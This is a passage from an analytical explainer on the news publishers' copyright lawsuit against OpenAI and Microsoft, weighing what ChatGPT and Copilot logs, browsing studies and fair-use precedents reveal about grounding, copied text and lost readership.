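| Results | Bing returns links with short snippets of text | Which articles came up, and the words in each snippet |
| Page request | ChatGPT decides which pages look relevant and requests them from the websites | The address of each page, unless a redaction hides it |
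| Excerpt | Browse picks out the relevant part of each page | The copied text, if OpenAI stored it |
| Answer | The model combines information from the excerpts and adds links | The full answer and the sources it links to |

OpenAI's brief includes a real exchange from 26 September 2024, in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. People used to take questions like this to a news site. The answer is a time and a place, which ChatGPT could have taken from any of several reports, so the wording may not reveal which ones it used. A link in the answer does not prove that ChatGPT opened the page, because it receives links with the search results.

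OpenAI also says the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. If the limit works, ChatGPT could fetch thousands of the publishers' articles and produce hardly any matching passages. The low count of copied text is therefore a poor measure of how often ChatGPT read the articles.

The page request is the only step that also leaves a record outside OpenAI. A website's server normally records each visit, and Browse identified itself to websites as "ChatGPT-User". If the publishers kept those records, they could count the visits without OpenAI's help and compare the total with the number they would expect from the sample. The records would not include users' questions, the answers, or visits to copies of the article on other websites. No public filing appears to report such a count.

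### The suspension of July 2023

The best public evidence that ordinary people got subscriber-only articles from ChatGPT comes from the first months of its Browse feature, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. According to Best of AI, which summarises a Times court filing, OpenAI introduced a version called Browse with Bing in May, and users found that it could get them past paywalls. If a user supplied a link and asked for the page's full text, Browse sometimes printed it.

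OpenAI switched Browse off in early July and brought it back in late September. The AI-ronman's *OpenAI Puts A Brake On Sneaky Paywall Workarounds!*, a newsletter from the time, attributes the shutdown to people reading paywalled articles.

Some users were open about why they liked it. Kowatek's *NYT to OpenAI* reports that thousands of people noticed a Reddit post about the trick, where one commenter wrote, "Enjoy it while it lasts." On OpenAI's forum, a paying subscriber complained that the company was removing the feature because it "reads the content of a site that the user asks for".

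The Times argued that such reports contradicted OpenAI's position that people had not used its products to get paywalled text. The Times has the stronger argument here, because these users were not working for a newspaper and had no lawsuit in mind. OpenAI can reply that it treated the problem as a fault and fixed it within weeks. The posts also don't show how many people got full articles, or how many of those articles came from the publishers in the case.

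The sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs covers the right months, so it could in principle supply those numbers. A conversation in which Browse reproduced a whole article should also be easy to find, since the answer would share hundreds of consecutive words with the original.

The experts do not seem to have found a complete article from these publishers, since the longest matches OpenAI reports are 29 and 43 words. If their searches covered answers that drew on live web browsing, the surviving conversations in the sample probably contain no complete article.

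If the sample showed no one using ChatGPT to get around paywalls, that would not mean it never happened. Browse with Bing was available for less than two of the sample's 24 months before OpenAI suspended it, so the sample may hold few conversations from that period. Users may also have deleted some of them. According to Belanger, the publishers claimed that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were the most likely to set their chats to delete. The publishers also said OpenAI destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued.

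### What the end date leaves out

The sample ends in November 2024, as OpenAI was expanding web search in ChatGPT. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search on 31 October 2024, mainly for paying subscribers, and opened it to free users in December. The sample can therefore include only the first month of the new service, before most users had access.

The sample begins in December 2022, before Browse existed, and OpenAI switched Browse off for nearly three months in 2023. Only paying subscribers could use it until May 2024, when OpenAI began opening it to free accounts. Most users therefore could not have had a grounded conversation in about 17 of the sample's 24 months.

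ChatGPT has also grown a great deal since then. It had 400 million weekly users by February 2025, according to the Ziff Davis complaint that Stein summarised. With more users and easier access to web search, there are almost certainly many more grounded conversations, and they probably make up a larger share of all conversations.

The sample covers the right period for claims about copying in 2023 and 2024, but it is a poor guide to how much ChatGPT relies on news sites now. Current reliance matters more if the court considers how continued copying of this kind would affect the publishers' market.

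### Search snippets and whole pages

OpenAI says that in more than 96% of the instances in which the publishers allege that Browse copied an article, Browse received only a search result from Bing. The result contained a short snippet, which ChatGPT used to judge whether the page was relevant. OpenAI never requested the page from the publisher's website.

This makes most of the alleged copies look minor, since a snippet may be a sentence or two and Bing, not OpenAI, took it from the article. The other instances, up to 4% of the total, are more serious because ChatGPT went on to request the page. OpenAI's public brief gives the percentage but not the total, so the upper limit could be 4,000 instances if the publishers identified 100,000 copies, or 400,000 if they identified ten million.

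The percentage also doesn't show that ChatGPT rarely opened news articles. One search can return many results, and ChatGPT may open only one or two, so snippets would outnumber page requests even if it opened an article after every search. The publishers' own blocks could have raised the figure further. In April 2024, the Times set its servers to refuse requests from ChatGPT-User, but Microsoft builds the Bing index with a separate crawler, bingbot, so ChatGPT could presumably still receive snippets of Times articles that it could no longer open.

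### Robots.txt and implied permission

OpenAI's main defence of Browse is fair use. Its fallback is that the publishers gave permission by failing to object. A website can use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. When OpenAI announced Browse on 23 March 2023, it gave the name of its browsing agent and said the agent would obey these files, so a two-line entry would have kept it out. OpenAI also published the internet addresses its bots used so that websites could block their requests.

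According to OpenAI, Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, yet the newspaper waited nearly a year to block the agent. The Intercept blocked it in January 2024. PPC Land notes that OpenAI also cites journalism research by the Reuters Institute, which found that 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. This shows that blocking was practical, but also that about half of these websites did not want OpenAI's crawlers.

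OpenAI argues from this history that any copies Browse made before the blocks were "impliedly licensed". It relies on a line of cases that began in 2006 with *Field v. Google*, in which a writer sued Google for showing stored copies of his web pages. The writer had known how to tell Google not to show them, and the court treated his silence as permission. OpenAI adds that search engines have copied almost the whole web on this understanding for decades, and that the publishers run their own web scrapers.

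The publishers reject this, arguing that copyright is not an "opt out" system, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They say they did object, through their terms of use, by blocking bots, and by suing.

The publishers can also point to a 2013 decision from the same federal court. The Associated Press had sued Meltwater, a news-monitoring service that copied its stories, and the court refused to treat the lack of a robots.txt block as permission. OpenAI says the judge had no expert evidence about robots.txt and wrongly assumed that it could only allow all crawling or forbid all of it. OpenAI gave its browsing and training agents separate names, so a publisher could permit one and refuse the other. This distinguishes OpenAI's case from Meltwater's, but a publisher could set a rule for each agent only after OpenAI had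 announced its name.

Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, ignored the publisher's robots.txt files, and that this broke a law against bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025. He compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign, which asks visitors to stay off but does not physically stop them.

The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI had implied permission, because ignoring a robots.txt instruction is a different issue from assuming permission when there is no such instruction. But it leaves OpenAI in a slightly awkward position. OpenAI escaped one claim because robots.txt is only a request, and it now wants the court to treat a publisher's failure to make that request as consent.

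OpenAI's argument is most persuasive for copying freely available Times articles between April and December 2023, when the newspaper knew about Browse but had not yet blocked it or sued. After the Times sued on 27 December, OpenAI could hardly assume that the newspaper consented. The argument is also weak for subscriber-only articles, because a paywall already shows that the publisher does not offer the text for free.

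Even if OpenAI wins on this point, the defence may not cover most of the alleged copies. Blocking ChatGPT-User would not have kept an article's snippet out of Bing's results. For these snippets, the question would be whether the publishers gave Microsoft's crawler permission, and whether that permission extended to an AI chatbot as well as a search engine.

### Why the publishers' motion targets Microsoft

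Until the court rules on sanctions against OpenAI, the publishers are seeking summary judgment on grounding and outputs only against Microsoft. This timing makes sense because, if the court sanctions OpenAI by finding that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" grounding, the publishers will no longer have to prove it from a sample they call distorted. They have no such sanction to wait for in Microsoft's case.

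Waiting is also risky for the publishers, because OpenAI has asked for judgment that Browse is lawful. If Stein agrees, a finding that ChatGPT grounded its answers on many of their articles would be of little use to them.

The evidence against Microsoft comes from Copilot. Microsoft runs the crawler, the search engine and the chatbot, so it is harder to dispute who copied what. Microsoft gave an expert for the publishers 8.2 million Copilot conversations, according to The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*. Microsoft says it chose conversations containing keywords that suggested Copilot had used the publishers' websites. It told the court that Copilot rarely reproduces even a full sentence from a news article, let alone enough to replace one.

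Microsoft chose the conversations for their connection to the publishers, which strengthens its argument about copied text. If Copilot seldom repeats articles in these conversations, it probably does so even less often in the rest.

But the same selection could help the publishers on grounding. If the keywords worked as Microsoft describes, many of the 8.2 million conversations may have drawn on the publishers' websites. Some matches will be false positives, such as conversations in which a user only mentions a newspaper. Still, a conversation in which Copilot read and summarised an article would support the grounding claim, even though the summary would not count as copied text. Nobody can calculate what share of all Copilot use the 8.2 million conversations represent without knowing how many Microsoft searched.

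The selection may also affect Microsoft's evidence about books. The 24 book matches that The Next Web reported also came from 8.2 million conversations. If these are the same conversations, Microsoft looked for copied novels in a collection chosen for its links to news sites. The true rate for books could be higher or lower than the rate in that collection, so comparing the collection's rate with the one OpenAI found in its broader sample is not very informative.

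Microsoft responds to the grounding claim by arguing that the publishers could have opted out. According to PayAuthors, the publishers say that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that paywalled content should be licensed. This testimony would weaken the opt-out argument for subscriber-only articles, though Microsoft could say that Nadella was describing good business practice, not a legal duty.

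Microsoft also has click-through data, which the ChatGPT conversations lack. It recorded how often people clicked from Copilot to the websites of the Times, the Daily News and Ziff Davis, and compared this with ordinary Bing searches. PPC Land reports that the rate was lower for Copilot, but the figures are blacked out in the public version of the publishers' brief.

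## Whether readers used ChatGPT in place of news sites

Microsoft's click data may show that Copilot sends readers to publishers less often than Bing does. But the publishers' theory of lost readers requires that people who want news learn enough from ChatGPT that they skip a visit or a subscription. The publisher must then lose money because it shows fewer advertisements, sells fewer subscriptions or earns fewer commissions on products it recommends.

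The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) calls ChatGPT and Copilot "substitutive products". In November 2025 the News Plaintiffs told Wang that OpenAI was resisting production of the logs to avoid handing over evidence of such substitution. The logs are good evidence of what people asked and what ChatGPT told them, but they provide almost no evidence of what those people would have done without it.

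### One invented conversation

In an invented example, a ChatGPT user asks one morning in 2024 whether the Denver school board voted to close any schools the night before. ChatGPT searches the web, opens a report in The Denver Post (one of the Daily News group's papers) and replies in 90 words that the board voted to close three schools, with a link to the report. The user asks which three, then asks when they will close, and leaves.

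| Step in the chain | What the log shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants news | The question, and that it concerns a vote the night before | Whether the user had already read about the vote elsewhere |
| ChatGPT tells them enough | The answers, the link, and the user leaving without a complaint | Whether the user was satisfied or gave up |
| The user skips a visit | Follow-up questions that the report would have answered, a hint that they did not open it | Any click on the link, and where they would have gone without ChatGPT |
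| The newspaper loses money | Nothing | The value of the visit, and whether the user already subscribes |

Without ChatGPT, this person might have read the Post's report, checked a local television station's website, asked another parent or waited for an email from the school.

ChatGPT's effect on the Post's traffic depends on how many people would have read the report without it. Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT about the vote and 50 follow the link to the Post. If 300 of the 1,000 would otherwise have read the report, the newspaper has lost 250 visits, or $5 at $20 of advertising per 1,000 visits. If only 40 would have read it, the Post has gained ten readers. The logs can show how many people asked, and click records could show how many followed the link, but estimating how many would have read the report anyway requires other evidence.

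Users occasionally tell ChatGPT that it has replaced a news source for them, for example by saying that they cancelled a newspaper subscription because they now get their news from ChatGPT. Such a remark would be persuasive evidence about that user, but so few people make one that nobody could use them to estimate how often ChatGPT replaces news sites.

### What people ask ChatGPT about

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the largest study of what people want from ChatGPT, in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations. They classed nearly 80% of usage as practical guidance, writing or seeking information. The information-seeking share grew from 14% to 24%, according to United Nations University. This category covers questions about people, current events, products and recipes, and National Review quotes the researchers as saying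 that it "appears to be a very close substitute for web search".

These two percentages are shares of ChatGPT usage at different times, but the publishers gave them to Wang as a range for the share of users who search for information. A quarter of all usage could come from a small group of heavy users or from nearly everyone, and that affects how many readers a newspaper might lose.

However, the category helps the publishers more than OpenAI's example of poaching an egg suggests. The Times sells a subscription to its recipes, and Ziff Davis earns money from product reviews. Someone who asks ChatGPT which laptop to buy may be skipping a visit to PCMag or CNET, both Ziff Davis sites. The share for news in the ordinary sense is at most 24% and probably far lower.

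Surveys suggest that a limited number of people could have switched from news sites to ChatGPT during much of the period that the 20 million logs cover. In February 2024, more than halfway through that period, 23% of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had ever used ChatGPT, and 17% had used it to learn something new, according to *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026). Learning something new covers much more than following the news.

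The experts could get a better answer from the sample, since they can sort its conversations by subject. Neither side appears to have said in its public filings what share of those conversations concerned the news.

### Avi Goldfarb's study for OpenAI

Researchers have to observe what people did elsewhere on the web to find out whether they skipped visits to news sites. OpenAI's *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on Avi Goldfarb, an economist the company hired as an expert. He used data on individual users to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' websites and found no effect.

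A study of this kind normally compares each person's visits to news sites before and after they start using ChatGPT. Events such as elections also affect how much news everyone reads, so the economist needs a comparison group, for example people who have not started using ChatGPT yet. If new users cut their visits to a site by 10% and the comparison group cuts its visits by 8%, ChatGPT may account for the 2-percentage-point difference, but not the whole 10% drop. In its summary of Goldfarb's work, OpenAI does not say how many people he followed, over what period, or whom he compared them with.

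Goldfarb had enough data to do this for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis. He had too little for the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, so he looked at their overall web traffic and found no effect there either.

Overall traffic is a much weaker test. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports that only 4.6% of active US households visited ChatGPT from a desktop computer in October 2024, near the end of the sample period. If all those households had previously visited a news site as often as everyone else, and then cut their visits by a fifth, the site would have lost less than 1% of its desktop visits from US households. Nobody would notice a fall that small amid the normal variation in a news site's traffic. Goldfarb could in principle detect it with his data on individuals, which makes his results for the three larger publishers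 more valuable.

OpenAI acknowledges in its brief that the publishers' experts criticise his analysis, but does not describe their criticisms. It replies that they have produced no data analysis of their own showing that ChatGPT reduced visits.

The value of Goldfarb's finding depends first on its margin of error. Suppose ChatGPT users visited the Times's site ten times a month on average, and his method could measure a change only to within half a visit. He would report no effect even if ChatGPT had reduced those visits by up to 5%. Across five million such users, that would be a loss of up to 2.5 million visits a month. His finding would be strong evidence against the publishers if the margin were narrow, but otherwise it would leave the question open.

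People also choose when to start using ChatGPT. A student beginning a politics degree may start using it and reading more news in the same month, and the extra reading would hide any visits that ChatGPT replaced. Most people could not search the web through ChatGPT until May 2024 or later, so a study that ended in 2023 would have covered a product that mostly could not provide the previous day's news. Counting visits could also miss lost subscriptions, because a reader might keep opening the Times's free pages but decide to stop paying.

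According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts say ChatGPT substitutes for news content because it satisfies people's demand for information. The experts assume, rather than measure, that people who got an answer from ChatGPT skipped a visit to a news site. OpenAI also argues that sales lost because ChatGPT supplied facts don't count in copyright law, which is a separate question from whether any sales were lost.

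According to PayAuthors, the publishers contend that the companies have to disprove harm to the market. If Stein agrees, the publishers have less need for their own study, but its absence is still noticeable. The Times knows who its subscribers are and could, for example, have asked those who cancelled whether they now get their news from a chatbot.

### Traffic, revenue and subscribers

The rest of OpenAI's economic case consists of the publishers' own business results. The public version of its brief hides many of them.

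| Publisher | What OpenAI's brief shows | What it blacks out |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Revenue is up substantially since ChatGPT's release; subscriber numbers beat the company's 12 million target in 2025 and are on course to reach 15 million by late 2027 | The trend in its web traffic |
| Daily News group | No figures | The trends in traffic and digital subscriptions |
| Ziff Davis | Revenue grew 3.5% in 2025; it did not name generative AI as a material risk in that year's annual report | The trend in traffic, and part of what it admitted about that risk |
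| The Intercept | OpenAI compares yearly contributions from members before and after ChatGPT's release | How they changed |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | It went through a merger in 2024 | The financial results that followed |

OpenAI quotes one of the publishers' own experts on what has happened to traffic at the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis since ChatGPT's release, but the key words are missing for all three. OpenAI presents the statements as an admission, so they presumably help its case, but they need not describe growth. Traffic that had been falling for years and kept falling at the same pace would also support OpenAI's argument. Elsewhere in the brief, OpenAI writes that the other publishers' traffic trends showed something (the word is blacked out) "and/or" that their finances improved, which suggests that finances did not improve at some of them.

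According to Stein (2025) in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc.*, in December 2024 Wang denied motions by OpenAI and Microsoft for more documents about the Times's revenue, website traffic and licensing.

The Times's results make it hard to argue that ChatGPT has done the newspaper serious damage so far. They do not rule out a smaller loss, because the Times might have passed 12 million subscribers sooner without ChatGPT. The Times also sells games, recipes and sports coverage, and someone who subscribes for the crossword may have stopped reading its news. OpenAI says on its website that the Times's business is "healthier than ever" and that other news companies have had financial trouble for two decades, starting long before ChatGPT.

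Total traffic can also hide opposite changes, such as a site losing visitors from search engines while gaining people who come directly to play a game. Data from outside the lawsuit can separate the two. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI (2025)* combines daily estimates of visits to publishers' websites, from 2019 to February 2026, with figures that divide visits by source, such as search, social media and links from other sites. A loss confined to search would fit the publishers' theory much better than a fall across every source.

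According to OpenAI, Ziff Davis did not believe as late as its 2024 financial year that threats from generative AI had materially affected its businesses. This is awkward for the publishers suing OpenAI, because a company has to be careful about what it tells investors, and Ziff Davis had a reason to blame AI once it had sued. But "material" is a high bar for a large company, and losing a few readers would not meet it.

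The two companies' advertising results have since diverged. PPC Land reports that the Times's digital advertising revenue was $114.0 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 20.7% from a year earlier. A day after that announcement, Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health media business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue there fell. ChatGPT could be one cause, since people ask chatbots about their health, but Google's AI summaries or a weak advertising market could equally explain the fall.

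### The argument that the articles are old news

OpenAI says the articles' age also explains why it finds no harm. By its count, more than 95% of the Times articles in the case predate the company's founding in late 2015. It says there is no evidence that people ask ChatGPT about the events in them, and argues that even if they did, this would not affect demand for today's breaking news.

The argument is strong for the articles it describes, because someone who asks ChatGPT about a 1975 city budget probably wasn't about to read that day's Times instead. But the remaining 5% could still be about 300,000 articles, and the percentage covers only the Times. It also excludes Browse, which can fetch stories published the same day.

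This makes the harm harder to attribute to training. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI, in its October 2026 brief, said ChatGPT can discuss current news because of web browsing, not training. The hypothetical Denver user got the news because ChatGPT opened an article that morning. The publishers could reply that training on millions of articles made ChatGPT explain the news well enough that people rely on it. But the logs would not show how much of that skill came from news articles and how much from the rest of its training data.

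### Independent studies of browsing

Academic researchers have tested whether people used ChatGPT instead of visiting news sites, using browsing data that Comscore collects from US households with their consent. Blank and colleagues tracked browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 households from 2021 to 2024, which covers all 24 months of the sample of ChatGPT logs.

The researchers looked at households' browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that already spent much of their time on websites for tasks a chatbot can do were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. The researchers used this difference to estimate how adoption changed browsing, rather than simply comparing people who chose ChatGPT with people who did not. They found that adoption reduced the time people spent on some kinds of website, mainly those a chatbot can most easily replace, such as search and news.

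The finding by Blank and colleagues is the most direct public evidence for the publishers' claim that ChatGPT drew people away from news sites during the sample period. Goldfarb's finding could also be right, though the two seem to conflict, because he counted visits to particular publishers and Blank and colleagues measured time spent on a whole category of websites. A household might visit the Times as often as before but spend less time there, or give up a free news site but keep the newspaper it pays for.

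But the method assumes that browsing habits in 2021 affected later changes in browsing only through ChatGPT, and households that read a lot of news in 2021, during the pandemic, might have cut back anyway. The researchers adjusted for the general mix of websites each household visited, which should reduce this problem. However, they also estimate that adopting ChatGPT multiplied the time spent on leisure websites by about four and a half (150 log points). An effect that large is hard to believe, and it suggests that some of the changes attributed to ChatGPT had other causes. The data also leave out phones, where many people read the news.

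Shi and colleagues used Comscore data from October 2024 to July 2025, so their study overlaps with the sample by only two months. They found that people went from ChatGPT to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another site, compared with 9.6% for Google. Websites that depend on advertising, as many news sites do, received a smaller share of the visits from ChatGPT than of the visits from Google.

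The gap between 5.4% and 31.1% does not measure lost visits, because a ChatGPT session is a whole conversation, while each Google search counts separately. Many people also open ChatGPT to draft a letter or fix code, and they would not have visited a news site to do that. The figures do show that a link in a ChatGPT answer is a poor replacement for a search result if a publisher depends on clicks.

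Shi and colleagues also found that households' searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly after they started using ChatGPT, then fell. Between 20 and 30 weeks after they started, searches were down by about 39% of the earlier average. The fall came sooner among households that started on or after 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. This suggests that web search made ChatGPT a better replacement for a search engine.

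Because households choose when to adopt ChatGPT, the researchers also made a comparison less affected by that choice. They compared people who were already using ChatGPT without an account, and who gained web search on that February date without choosing to, with people who had used Google's chatbot Gemini. Conventional searches did not detectably change overall. They fell by 3.71 a week, or 35.8%, among households that had previously searched relatively little, but not among heavier searchers. The researchers also found signs of fewer visits from search engines to software tools and consumer brands' websites, but those estimates were statistically weak and did not concern news.

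A drop in searching would hurt some publishers more than others. Blank and colleagues cite research by Padilla and others, who found that people who adopted chatbots made fewer searches for information but not fewer searches for a particular website. Readers who reach the New York Times by typing its name into Google probably still do. A product-review site that relies on people finding it through searches like "best laptop" is at greater risk, so Ziff Davis may have more to lose than the Times.

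All these results come from an earlier stage in ChatGPT's growth. According to Shi and colleagues, OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only ChatGPT requests that trigger a web search. Even if Goldfarb is right about the years he studied, his finding may not hold for 2026.

### Google's AI summaries and the click figures

Since May 2024, Google has shown many US searchers an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above its links. PPC Land cites a randomised study in which these summaries cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%. This is stronger evidence than the public evidence about ChatGPT, because a randomised experiment is much better at identifying a cause than a comparison of people who chose different products. But OpenAI is not responsible for Google's summaries, and a publisher whose traffic fell in 2025 cannot assume that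 ChatGPT was the reason.

Goldfarb's approach helps separate ChatGPT's effect from that of Google's AI Overviews, because people with and without ChatGPT both see the overviews. The separation is imperfect because people who move some of their questions to ChatGPT search Google less and therefore see fewer AI Overviews. If that spares the publishers some losses from Google, it could partly hide their losses from ChatGPT. The 31.1% figure for Google has a similar problem, since it already reflects any clicks lost to AI Overviews.

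According to PPC Land, the publishers' brief also cites a claim by the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. The claim is that Google copied two pages for every visitor it sent to a website in 2015, and that by June 2025 Google was copying 18 pages per visitor and OpenAI 1,500. Cloudflare's published figure for OpenAI in mid-2025 was 1,091.

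These ratios are good evidence that OpenAI takes far more pages from websites than it sends visitors to them, but poor evidence that readers used ChatGPT in place of news sites. They appear to include pages copied for training, which no user had asked to see. Copying twice as many pages would double the ratio even if no reader changed their habits.

A remark by Microsoft's lead counsel may help the publishers more. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) quotes the publishers' brief, in which the lawyer says the advantage of chatbots is that "they are actually designed to answer your question" instead of returning a series of links. This supports the idea that people can stop at the answer, but it does not establish how many of them would otherwise have gone to a newspaper.

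### News articles written with AI

The publishers also say they can lose readers who never ask ChatGPT for news, because other people can use OpenAI's models to write articles in bulk and publish them on websites that look like local newspapers. According to PPC Land, the publishers calculate that a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. Their example is Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

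A reader of such a site may never have used ChatGPT, so a study of people who adopt it could miss the loss. The 20 million logs also offer little evidence of it, because anyone producing articles on that scale would probably use OpenAI's API, which the sample excludes.

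## What the log evidence means for fair use

In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court said that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a judge has to examine each use separately. OpenAI's low count of copied news passages could therefore help it much more on one claim than on another.

That case began with Lynn Goldsmith's 1981 photograph of the musician Prince. Three years later, Vanity Fair paid her $400 to let Andy Warhol base one illustration on it, but he made a series. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's owner paid the Warhol Foundation $10,000 to print another picture from the series and paid Goldsmith nothing. The court held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith because both pictures illustrated magazine stories about Prince. It did not decide whether hanging Warhol's version in a museum would be fair use.

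The news publishers divide the copying in their case into five stages: acquisition, training, grounding, outputs, and one that is redacted in the public version of their brief. The logs bear mainly on training, grounding, and outputs.

| Use | If ChatGPT often repeated articles | If it rarely did | If it mostly summarised facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI could no longer say that the copied articles stay out of public view | OpenAI keeps that argument, but may still face claims about competition | The market harm counts only if the court accepts competition from new text |
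| Grounding | ChatGPT would look like a service that hands out other people's articles | OpenAI must still justify the copies that users never see | OpenAI can say it copied pages only to extract facts; the publishers can say it was delivering the news |
| Output | Many answers would need a fair use defence | Few answers would need one | Most answers would not infringe, so they would need no defence |

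Stein must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above him. He may consider rulings from California or other appeals courts but does not have to follow them.

### Training and the text that reaches users

OpenAI argues that the publishers wrote their articles to engage readers, while OpenAI used them to teach its models language patterns and facts. It relies mainly on *Authors Guild v. Google*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2015. Google had scanned millions of library books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets around their search terms. The court found this highly transformative and a fair use. Google had copied every book in full, but the judges cared more about how much of the text it showed to the public.

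On that reasoning, frequent regurgitation would weaken OpenAI's defence of both training and individual answers. A model that regularly gave people Times articles would be more like a free archive than a search index. The 24 matches in 20 million conversations support OpenAI on this point.

In June 2025, two trial judges in California ruled for AI companies on training, in cases where the models had given users little or no copied text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books but could not keep pirated copies in a permanent library. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Anthropic's chatbot gave users infringing text, and Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if the chatbot had done so. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, experts who tried to extract the plaintiffs' books from Meta's models got no more than about 50 words from any book. Judge Vince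 Chhabria ruled for Meta, though he was much more sympathetic than Alsup to authors' concerns about competition.

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that training reveals nothing to the public and that possible future outputs have no bearing on whether training is fair use. If Stein agrees, the logs would be almost irrelevant to that question, and OpenAI could win on training even if the logs were full of copied articles.

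That position is hard to reconcile with *Authors Guild v. Google*, which the government relies on heavily. The court in that case approved Google's internal copies partly because Google strictly limited what searchers could see. The government also says that, at most, a very small fraction of outputs would reveal protected text, which it would not need to say if outputs did not matter.

The publishers deny that training has a new purpose. According to PayAuthors, they argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied articles to deliver news to readers, just as the publishers do. They also argue that *Warhol* requires a justification for the copying, and that the companies have none because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalise. If the experts did say this, it could also help OpenAI, because if the models gained little from news articles in particular,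 the articles probably add little to the models' appeal.

### The Ross ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up whose search tool showed users none of the text the company had copied. Ross had trained the tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The trial judge had found that Ross infringed 2,243 headnotes, as ABA Journal reported, and that its copying was not fair use.

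Ross's tool answered lawyers' questions with court opinions, not headnotes. Sag (2025) explains in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the trial judge thought this was too similar to what Westlaw does to be transformative. According to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the Third Circuit upheld the result and agreed that the headnotes are copyrightable.

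The ruling helps the publishers because a low count of copied passages may not protect a product that competes with the works it was built on. But Ross competed with Westlaw much more directly than ChatGPT competes with a newspaper. Ross's lawyers conceded at the appeal hearing that "at some level" its product and Westlaw's are the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. OpenAI would not concede that about ChatGPT and a newspaper. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI.

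Opinion on the *Thomson Reuters* ruling is divided along the same lines as opinion on the OpenAI case. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and has filed a brief for the plaintiffs. Authors Alliance, which has filed a brief for OpenAI and Microsoft, thinks the court was wrong about how close a statement of law must be to the law itself before no one can own it.

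In April 2026 the Third Circuit had reached the opposite result in a case about UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes. It held that the site had probably made fair use of privately written safety standards even though it reproduced them word for word. Sterne Kessler attributes the result to UpCodes' purpose of telling people what the law is and to the standards body's failure to prove that the site was taking its customers. Users could read the copied standards on UpCodes but saw none of the text that Ross copied, so the amount of copied text shown to users cannot explain both results.

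### Grounding

The companies have more trouble showing a new purpose for grounding, because ChatGPT may fetch an article to answer a question about the event the article covers. OpenAI calls Browse "an interactive research tool" and relies on cases in which a company copied a protected work to get at something in it that nobody owns.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade had copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The federal appeals court in California held that this was fair use because Accolade had no other way to reach the functional parts of the code. OpenAI can argue that a computer has to copy a page to read it. But unlike Accolade, which used what it learned to make new games, ChatGPT may use a news story to tell someone the news.

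*Fox News v. TVEyes*, a 2018 Second Circuit decision, is closer to the publishers' case. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock. For about $500 a month, its clients could search the recordings for a word and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal. The court accepted that letting clients watch the clips was somewhat transformative, but held that it was not fair use. News segments are short, so a ten-minute clip usually gave clients everything they wanted from the broadcast. The court also thought that TVEyes had taken money Fox could have earned from licences, since TVEyes's success showed that people would pay for such a service.

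The logs could help show whether Browse is more like TVEyes' search function or its clips. In the early summer of 2023, when Browse sometimes printed whole articles on request, it provided much the same service as the clips. An answer that gives a few facts and a link is closer to a search result. The low match count suggests that most answers are like search results, but the publishers say the sample has lost many of its grounded conversations, which are the ones that matter here.

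OpenAI has a good argument from *Authors Guild v. Google* for the copies that users never see, because Google also kept complete books out of public view. The publishers have a good reply, which is that Google helped people find books, while ChatGPT often gives people the information they would have opened the article to get.

### Facts and wording

The second fair use factor, the nature of the work, slightly favours OpenAI because the articles are published and mostly factual. OpenAI cites a list of sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a day's snowfall totals for Colorado. Copyright protects little in material like this, but it protects a lot in an investigation or a feature. In both the Google and TVEyes cases, the Second Circuit rejected the idea that people may freely copy news reports because they are factual. This factor seldom decides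 a case, and the logs have almost no bearing on it.

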